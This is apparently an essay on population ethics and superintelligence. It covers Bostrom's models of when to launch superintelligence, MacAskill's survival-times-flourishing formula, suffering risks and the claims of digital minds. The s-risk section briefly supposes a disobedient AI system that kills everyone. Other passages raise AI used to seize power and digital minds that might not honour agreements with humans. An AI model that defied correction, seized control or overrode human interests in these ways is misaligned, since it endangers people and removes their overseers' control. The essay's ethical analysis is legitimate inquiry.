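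Giving priority to people who are worse off favors a shorter delay, because people who are old or seriously ill may not live to see a later launch, and people with miserable lives have less to lose from an early one. One objection is that a person who has lived 70 years has already had a full life and gains little from more, so the young have the stronger claim, and they have reason to wait. Bostrom suspects that this intuition comes from the poor health and loneliness that often accompany old age now, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

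### Moving quickly, then pausing

Safety research may go faster once researchers have the system they are trying to make safe. Until then, they have to study weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Bostrom expects rapid progress during the first months after artificial general intelligence becomes available, then slower progress once the easier problems are solved. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on.

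This makes a pause shortly before deployment more valuable than an equally long one earlier. If such a system is five years away, and the risk is 50% now and falls by 5% a year until the system arrives, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the risk is 20% now, the best pause is about nine months.

Bostrom also supposes that people can shorten the five years of development. In the case with a 50% risk, it is best to skip them and still pause for 1.3 years. Launch then comes five years earlier, but the chance of killing everyone at launch is about 26% instead of 20%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei's case for slowing down in 2026 relies partly on the same point about studying real systems.

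Another model adds safety tests, which a more dangerous system is more likely to fail. The best policy is to launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. In both cases the tests make people better off on average, but only if developers are willing to act on the results.

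Bostrom warns that the models treat timing as though someone could set it at will. A badly designed pause might drive development into secret military programmes or less cautious countries. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards might be dangerously abrupt. A temporary ban might also become permanent.

Bostrom finds a pause by a single leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But the developer's lead may be only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, though an exemption for national security might move the work into the armed forces. A strict international ban would avoid some of these problems but carry a greater risk of never ending. As a more limited measure, the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres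 were idle. Bostrom says that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### What a year of delay costs

Bostrom reports that 170,000 people die every day. He doesn't convert this into a break-even level of risk, but the calculation is short. A year's delay costs

170,000 × 365 ≈ 62 million lives.

If extinction would kill 8 billion people, lowering its probability by 0.78 percentage points saves the same number in expectation. Counting only deaths among people alive today, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 points.

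This calculation assumes that a successful launch would eventually stop almost all ordinary deaths, and that everyone would benefit. It also counts each death equally. That is reasonable if an 80-year-old and a child could both live another 1,400 years, but if superintelligence could not reverse ageing, most people who die during the delay would lose far fewer years than a child killed by extinction. Finally, the calculation assumes that the delay creates no new dangers and that the launch is certain to succeed. If there is a 20% chance that the launch kills everyone, launching without the delay would save only 80% of the 62 million on average, and the break-even point falls to about 0.6 points.

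On the total view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by one in a billion, by the exchange rate in Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" and assuming a future that lasts a billion years. That is nearly 8 million times less than the 0.78 percentage points needed on the other view. But this calculation leaves out other dangers during the wait. Ord estimates a 3% existential risk from engineered pandemics over a century, or about 0.03% a year. If superintelligence would end that risk, a year's delay has to reduce the danger from AI by at least 0.03 points. The thresholds on the two views then differ by a factor of about 26, which is still large but far less than 8 million.

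The recommended delays are also based on a death rate that is too high in the near term. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% a year. Among 8 billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. Most deaths will come late in the 40 years, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. This does not affect the 97% limit, which depends only on the average number of years left.

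The next table shows how much this matters when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The last three rows apply the paper's reasoning to different inputs and are not in the paper itself.

| Assumptions | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count, basic model | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, with a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 15% |
| The same, with life twice as good after launch | none | 20% |
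| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 18% |
| Basic model, with the actual yearly death rate of 0.78% | 11 years | 6% |
| Total view, with other extinction risks of 0.03% a year | 40 years | 0.3% |
| Total view, with no other extinction risks | 160 years | about 1 in 100 million |

The 11-year figure is slightly too high, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. Even so, correcting the death rate changes the advice more than any other adjustment for people alive today. It also weakens the case for skipping five years of development in the earlier example. With the actual death rate, about 4% of people alive today would die in those five years, but skipping them adds six percentage points of extinction risk. More people would survive if development took the full five years, so the only remaining reason to skip them is impatience for a better life.

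The total view recommends much shorter delays than the 10 million years that Bostrom's 2003 estimate would allow for a one-percentage-point reduction in risk. His figure is the longest delay worth accepting for that reduction. If research kept removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, very little would be left after 160 years, and further waiting would achieve almost nothing. If research stalled earlier, the total view would allow a far longer search for another way to make progress, longer than people alive today could wait.

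### Longer lives and higher incomes

The case for speed would be much weaker if superintelligence only made people rich. Charles Jones considers this case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simple example, AI makes income grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year that people use it to drive growth. A planner chooses when to stop using it, aiming to maximise the chance of survival multiplied by the wellbeing that the final income provides.

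The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner runs AI for 40 years. Income rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. But if wellbeing levels off towards a ceiling, the planner may stop after about four and a half years, when income is 57% higher and the total risk is a little over 4%. Even unlimited wealth would then raise wellbeing by only a sixth, which would not justify more than a one in seven chance of extinction.

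The prospect of longer life changes the result because people would then be risking years of life to gain more years. Someone who would not risk their life for a larger house might still risk it for a cure. If AI halved a constant death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. A person who valued every year equally could justify a one-off risk of death of up to 50% for that gain alone. Jones finds that the tolerable risk rises greatly when AI can reduce mortality, as Bostrom notes in his paper. A person-affecting argument for haste therefore depends mainly on the claim that superintelligence would defeat ageing.

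The argument also requires that nothing else will greatly slow ageing soon. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years even without superintelligence. They would then decline no more during a 50-year wait for safer AI than they now would in about 10 years. A reader objected that the paper models many rates of safety progress but never estimates how likely such a medical advance is. Bostrom answered that progress on ageing had been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He regarded that possibility as a further reason to pause late.

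Readers also suggested cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people who die before superintelligence is launched could still benefit from it. Bostrom thought there was a reasonable chance that existing methods already preserve enough of the brain for revival, but hardly anyone uses them, and he saw formidable social obstacles to wider use.

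### What people alive today want

We can count only people alive today without assuming that they care only about their own lifespans. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end.

Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. He replied that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had set aside. He concedes a good deal here, because extinction frustrates the wish of any living person who wants humanity to continue after her death, and a person-affecting view that counts people's wishes has to include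 that one.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the view in Bostrom's paper so narrow that it should not guide society at all. He compared it to the outlook of someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing others to do so. He also asked what a politician would say if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, even though nobody would die early. On the paper's view, it would be bad only if it made existing people's lives worse.

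Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might live over future aeons. They spend much more on benefits for the present population than on nuclear waste or climate change, and they leave large debts behind. Another commenter supported him by citing falling birth rates and Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people do not judge extinction uniquely bad. But neither argument shows that people are indifferent to humanity's survival, since they can care about the future far less than a total utilitarian does and still care about it. In the same experiments, participants were also much more likely to see extinction as uniquely bad after a short reminder about the long-term future.

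Even a little concern for others changes the advice. The reader who found the misprint recalculated the basic model, assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, they would accept a delay of 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would drop from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%. If they would give up half, the delay would be at least 28 years in every case the reader examined. Even that might not seem unreasonable to people who would still expect to live for centuries.

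The same discussion included a version of Parfit's comparison. One option is a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone a very long life. The other is a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the remaining 3% very long lives. The expected number of years of life is the same, so the simplest model ranks the two options equally. The reader thought the second option was clearly monstrous, but still better than the first, because the survivors could have descendants. Anyone who shares that preference gives some weight to humanity's survival, and so does not hold the view the model assumes.

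Bostrom answered that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to distinguish killing a random part of the population from allowing technology to advance, and that many people object to such unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to distinguish the two options, and also reasons not to base a decision on average life expectancy alone.

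### Who would get the extra years

Average life expectancy can also rise when very few people benefit. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* imagined a case in which only about 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Each would gain 1,360 years, but the average across 8 billion people would rise by about four hours. Launching would then raise the average only if the risk of extinction were below about one in 78,000.

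Less extreme cases are more troubling. If 1% of people receive the treatment and everyone else still has 40 years, the average is 53.6 years, and the limit on acceptable risk is 25%. At a risk of 20%, launching would raise the average but reduce the life expectancy of the other 99% from 40 years to 32.

Bostrom acknowledges that the citizens of a leading country, or the people who take part in a successful launch, might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the paper. This omission matters for his argument about priority to the worse off, because poor people have the strongest reason to favour an early launch only if they will share in the benefits. Otherwise, they would risk their remaining years for treatments that other people will receive.

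### Who should decide

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, writes that he was shocked to see Bostrom, a leading figure in the study of existential risk, publish such a paper. He calls the paper's statement that it considers only the person-affecting perspective "a kind of deniability clause", since Bostrom can answer critics who call the advice reckless by saying that he was only working out what one view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and to leave the analysis from the other view for a future that may never come. He fears that policymakers, or company leaders such as Amodei, will use the paper to justify pressing on toward superintelligence.

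In response to a similar objection from Kulveit, Bostrom said he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct overall. He thinks it may deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly where each moral view's influence is proportional to how plausible we find it. He accepted that people might quote the paper misleadingly.

Philosophers routinely work out the consequences of views they don't hold, and Bostrom states in his title which people he is considering. But some sentences in the paper leave out that restriction. He calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, although the comparison omits everyone who might live later, since a patient's children survive a failed operation.

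The comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent. A surgeon may offer a dangerous operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. Häggström argues that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. In his view, Bostrom's silence on consent shows a "shockingly elitist mindset".

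In his exchange with Kulveit, Bostrom said that we can study what a choice would do for different people without settling who should make it. He expected the decision to come from processes that were neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, and wanted to know how people with some influence might improve it. This fairly defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't meet Häggström's demand. Averaging the remaining lifespans of 8 billion people hides large differences in age, health, patience and hope for their descendants. A healthy 20-year-old could wait 30 years for a safer launch and probably still benefit, while most 80-year-olds could not. Even if both cared only about themselves, they would have good reason to vote for different dates.

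## After survival: the quality of the future, suffering and digital minds

Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence end in either extinction or a long and healthy life for people alive today. Anyone who also cares about later generations has to ask how good the future will be if humanity survives. Longtermists increasingly ask this question. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, a post on the EA Forum, says that a decade ago they mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone, but now they more often work on dangers they do not expect to cause extinction, such as an extreme concentration of power. Some of this work would do little for people alive today, so the case for it depends more on population ethics.

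### Survival multiplied by value

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, opens a series of essays from Forethought on how to make good futures better. He separates two things we could improve. Surviving, or S, is the chance that humanity gets through this century without extinction, permanent disempowerment or a similar catastrophe. Flourishing, or F, is the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the best future we could feasibly reach. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) derives a formula from these definitions. A future after such a catastrophe is worth roughly zero, so the expected value of the future is

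V = S × F.

MacAskill's illustration sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which is close to what he believes. The future is then worth 8% of the best one. Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Raising F to 100% without reducing the risk would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. The table repeats the comparison for other values that MacAskill and Forethought consider.

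| S | F | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting the future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |

The ratio is large only if survivors would probably achieve a small part of what they could. MacAskill thinks this is true even of a world free of poverty and disease, with plenty of everything people now want. One reason to think so is the view that value rises in proportion to the number of flourishing beings. On that view, a happy civilisation that used only a tenth of the reachable stars would achieve 10% of the possible value. Someone who thinks value levels off once a large, happy civilisation exists might put the same future close to 100%.

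The formula also leaves out near-term effects, so the deaths of 8 billion people play no part in the 2 points. The rest depends on how future people count. On the total view, both factors matter. The wide person-affecting view that Greaves and MacAskill discussed pairs each person in one outcome with someone in the other. On that view, extinction does not make the far future worse, so the 2 points disappear. Better lives for whoever comes later still count, so a longtermist with this view should work only on making future lives better. If the best future is best because it holds ten times as many people, each no happier than before, it is no improvement on this view, because nine tenths of them have no counterpart.

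The scale doesn't work under the strict asymmetry, which gives happy new lives no value. The best possible future is then worth no more than an empty one, and any future that contains misery is worth less. Forethought states that it assumes F is positive. If F were −5%, removing the 20% risk would lower the value of the future from −4% to −5%.

Forethought also argues that survival is worth less than the formula implies, because a world that needs saving is probably badly run. In its example, the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. F still averages 10% and the risk still averages 20%. But if someone's work prevents a catastrophe, the odds are 19 to 1 that the world was badly run, and the future they saved has an expected value of 1.9%, about a fifth of the average.

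If humans went extinct, another civilisation might also replace ours. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build one if humans alone died out. If no intelligent life from Earth settled our part of space, it puts the chance that aliens would at about 50%. On the total view, it makes no difference who lives the good lives, so a replacement would make our extinction less of a loss. Someone who wants humanity to finish what earlier generations began would not accept a replacement.

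### Would the improvements last?

The size of a problem is no reason to work on it if nobody can affect it. Most consequences of most actions fade, and few people in the past could have predicted what would benefit us now. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the EA Forum, one reader doubts that our actions can matter for millions of years. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote two of the essays with MacAskill, answers that he isn't confident they can either, but finds it plausible enough to influence priorities where there is a believable explanation of how a decision has systematic long-run effects.

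Like Greaves and MacAskill's argument, these arguments usually involve something that becomes permanent. MacAskill therefore suggests preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, and deciding carefully how to govern space and what rights to grant digital beings. He also suggests giving advanced AI good values, the ability to reflect on them, and a willingness to accept correction.

Suppose the same effort could remove either 1% of the existential risk or 1% of the shortfall in quality. Given the ratio of 36, work on quality would break even if its improvements had only a 1 in 36 chance of lasting. But if the effort could remove only 0.01% of the shortfall, reducing existential risk would be nearly three times as valuable, even if every improvement in quality lasted.

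Thorstad's objection that later catastrophes will probably cut the future short does not affect this comparison. Forethought assumes that nothing we do now changes the chance of surviving later centuries, so a low chance shrinks both gains by the same proportion, though it also makes both less attractive relative to bednets.

MacAskill says the strongest argument against his position is that the work may achieve little, and Forethought gives several reasons why it might. Settling the rights of AI systems or the ownership of distant planets would require new laws, often international ones, whereas a single foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for AI safety research. Questions about deep space may also arise only after AI systems can do much of the thinking, which would make early work redundant. AI safety took many years to develop as a field, perhaps longer than the time left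 before superintelligence. Forethought replies that the work could still be worthwhile even if these problems reduced its value by 90%, and that people may settle some of these questions early. In MacAskill's illustration, a 90% cut would reduce the ratio from 36 to 3.6.

Forethought's newsletter adds that work on AI safety and pandemics also looked hopeless a decade ago, until concerted effort made it tractable. A reader asked whether anyone is safer as a result. The question is fair, because a field can gain researchers, money and ideas without measurably reducing the risk.

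Another commenter in the discussion thread agreed that the best futures are a narrow target, but took this as a reason not to aim at them. The commenter suggested that society could instead improve its institutions so that it moves reliably towards something better than it has now. MacAskill can accept much of this, because by his own estimates even a modest improvement in F is worth a great deal, and he warns against committing to any particular utopia. His nearer goal is "viatopia", a condition in which existential risk is low, many moral outlooks can flourish and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

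Moorhouse also says longtermism is "rarely a crux" when he chooses among Forethought's topics, because most or even all of them could matter enormously within our own lifetimes. This is convincing for the seizure of power, which would harm people alive today. It fits less well with Forethought's claim that the quality of the future is perhaps 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival because the public has little interest in it. We have less reason to expect others to neglect a topic if it matters a lot to people alive today. Whether civilisation makes the best use of resources outside the solar system is neglected for the reason Forethought gives, but someone who counts only present people has little reason to care about it.

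### Preventing misery before extinction

The series says little about futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill wanted a more focused argument and did not consider such futures very unlikely. These futures are the main concern of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. On the total view, this hardly changes the value of the future, since there is only one unhappy being for every 10 billion happy ones, but on the strict asymmetry it is a catastrophe with over a quadrillion victims for each person now alive.

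The same person has reason to put s-risks ahead of extinction, since preventing extinction makes it more likely that there will be a future in which such things can happen. Suppose survival normally leads to a future with 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of misery, but could lead to one with 100 units of happiness and 50 of misery. One AI project lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point. Another lowers the chance of the crueller future by half a point. Leaving aside the deaths of people alive at the time, the first project is worth

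0.01 × (100 − 1) = 0.99

on the total view, and the second is worth 0.005 × 49 = 0.245. On the strict asymmetry the second is still worth 0.245, but the first is worth −0.01, because it makes a future with some misery slightly more likely.

This changes which AI research looks valuable. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, making AI systems do what people intend is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks. It isn't sufficient because an obedient system could serve a dictator who wants his enemies tortured forever, and it isn't necessary because a disobedient system could kill everyone and then fill the universe with machines that feel nothing. Someone whose first concern is suffering would therefore care less about obedience in general and more about who controls the systems, whether they would carry out cruel threats and whether they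 would create minds that suffer.

According to the guide, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. If the crueller future in the example had only a one in 10,000 chance of happening, removing that chance entirely would be worth 0.0049 on either view. A total utilitarian would then strongly prefer the project against extinction, but someone who accepts the strict asymmetry would still choose the project against misery.

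Alexander's appeal to the listener's own survival does not work for s-risks. *antimonyanthony's Shortform* argues that near-term and long-term priorities differ for people who put preventing suffering first, because s-risks seem very unlikely to affect anyone in the near future.

Critics object that these views imply extinction would be good, as the strict asymmetry does if the future holds enough misery. A common answer is that people who hold these views still have practical reasons not to try to cause extinction. A commenter on *Longtermism which doesn't care about extinction*, who gives priority to suffering, thinks it unhelpful to say the position doesn't care about existential risk, because there are many good reasons to cooperate with people who have other values. In the example, both sides value the project against the crueller future equally and could fund it together, but total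 utilitarians would be unlikely to work with a group that was also trying to bring about extinction. Any such attempt would also harm people whose welfare matters on every view, and a failed attempt could leave the survivors in a more violent world.

Other answers concern the facts. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* points out that it matters whether all life ends or only humanity does. The end of all life might be an improvement if wild animal suffering makes the world bad on balance and nothing would change that. If only humans died out, the animals would remain. If humanity survives, it might one day relieve the animals' suffering or spread it to other planets, and there is no reliable way to tell which is more likely.

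Another option is to weaken the asymmetry. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) describes a version, credited to Teruji Thomas, that requires only that the future contain at least as much happiness as misery in total. Happy lives can then make up for miserable ones, so a future with 100 units of happiness and 1 of misery is no worse than extinction. But the 10²⁵ unhappy beings among 10³⁵ happy ones then also lose most of their claim to priority.

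Cooperation and doubts about the facts give someone who holds the strict view good reasons not to seek extinction, but they don't make extinction bad. Many critics will find that hard to accept, even if the view's defenders behave peacefully. The problem is smaller for people who are unsure about the view. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that preventing intense suffering comes first on several plausible moral views and matters a great deal on many others, so a person can support the work without accepting the asymmetry. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* also treats the priority of reducing s-risks as a matter of degree, and names improving the political system and reducing malevolence as projects that are good on many views.

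### When the number of minds is a choice

The size of the human population results from the separate decisions of a vast number of families. If AI systems can have interests that matter morally, a company or government with enough computers could choose the number of beings directly. If it started with one such system and doubled the number of copies every month, after 33 months it would have more copies than there are people. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, finds it highly uncertain whether conscious systems would have any commercial value, but warns of a very rapid population explosion if they do.

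Shulman and Bostrom call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more wellbeing out of a given amount of resources than any human could. Apart from copying, they describe many ways a digital mind might qualify. It could need few resources to run, feel pleasure that doesn't fade with boredom, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least 14 stars exist. It could also think thousands of times faster than a person, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year. Speeding up an existing mind benefits that mind, so this gain counts even on views that give no value to creating new minds.

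*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that the 2020 paper conflates two ways of outweighing human interests. A single being might have a stronger claim than any human, or many ordinary beings might have stronger claims in total. Copying produces only the second result. Someone who refuses to add up claims across individuals could accept that a single super-beneficiary takes priority over any human and still deny that a billion copies of an ordinary being do.

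It is also unclear whether a billion copies count as a billion beings. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running in another place. Even if each copy is a new person, the total view favours repeating a slightly better life over having the same number of people live rich and varied lives. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes this comparison. According to the essay, most people would overwhelmingly choose variety, and MacAskill has become troubled by the total view's implication.

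The total view and person-affecting views disagree more sharply about deletion. A company might erase each digital mind after a month and run a newer edition on the same hardware. If every edition is equally happy, total happiness stays the same, so nothing is lost on the total view. On a person-affecting view, each erased mind loses the rest of a life that could have been very long, and its replacement's happiness does not make up for that loss. A person-affecting view therefore gives existing digital minds more protection, even though it places less value on creating them.

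On the total view, failing to fill the future with super-beneficiaries would waste most of its potential. On a strict person-affecting view, we have no duty to create them, and we have a duty not to if they would harm people alive today. On the asymmetry, the most important thing is to avoid creating miserable minds, even if this makes existing people much worse off.

These disagreements about creating digital minds no longer matter once the minds exist, because existing minds have claims of their own. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. If a government can pay 100 people exactly what a human needs to live, and 9,900 digital minds then join them with equal rights, each equal share falls to a hundredth of what a human needs. A digital mind needs only a 120th, so it can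 live on that share, but the humans starve. The digital minds would also have 99% of the votes.

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. On the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as keeping all the resources, because digital minds would make the world so much richer.

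That depends on how much extra wealth improves wellbeing. If total wealth grew a millionfold and the human population stayed the same, a 0.01% share would make people 100 times richer than they are now. If wellbeing approaches a ceiling, and each doubling of wealth halves the remaining distance, they would get 99% of the wellbeing they could gain from owning everything. But if every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing, they would get only a third, because their wealth would grow tenfold twice while total wealth did so six times. For the same share to give them 90%, total wealth would have to grow by a factor of 10⁴⁰. Total utilitarians give up almost nothing under the compromise in either case, so humans have more to lose from a bad bargain than total utilitarians do.

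Humans would also need some assurance that digital minds, which would be faster, more capable and far more numerous, would respect the agreement. Limits on copying digital minds would help. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such limits need not be discriminatory, because governments would also ration births, or make parents pay a bond to cover each child's needs, if people could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Someone who made copies of himself to win an election might have to share one vote with them.

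They also consider designing the new minds to support human privileges. The minds would then sincerely endorse the arrangement, but this resembles parents engineering their children to be content with less, which would make most people uneasy. On a person-affecting view, it is hard to say whom this wrongs, because a mind with different preferences might well have been a different mind. The contented mind therefore can't complain that its makers should have built it to want more. This is Parfit's non-identity problem again, except that the makers would know exactly whom they were choosing to create.
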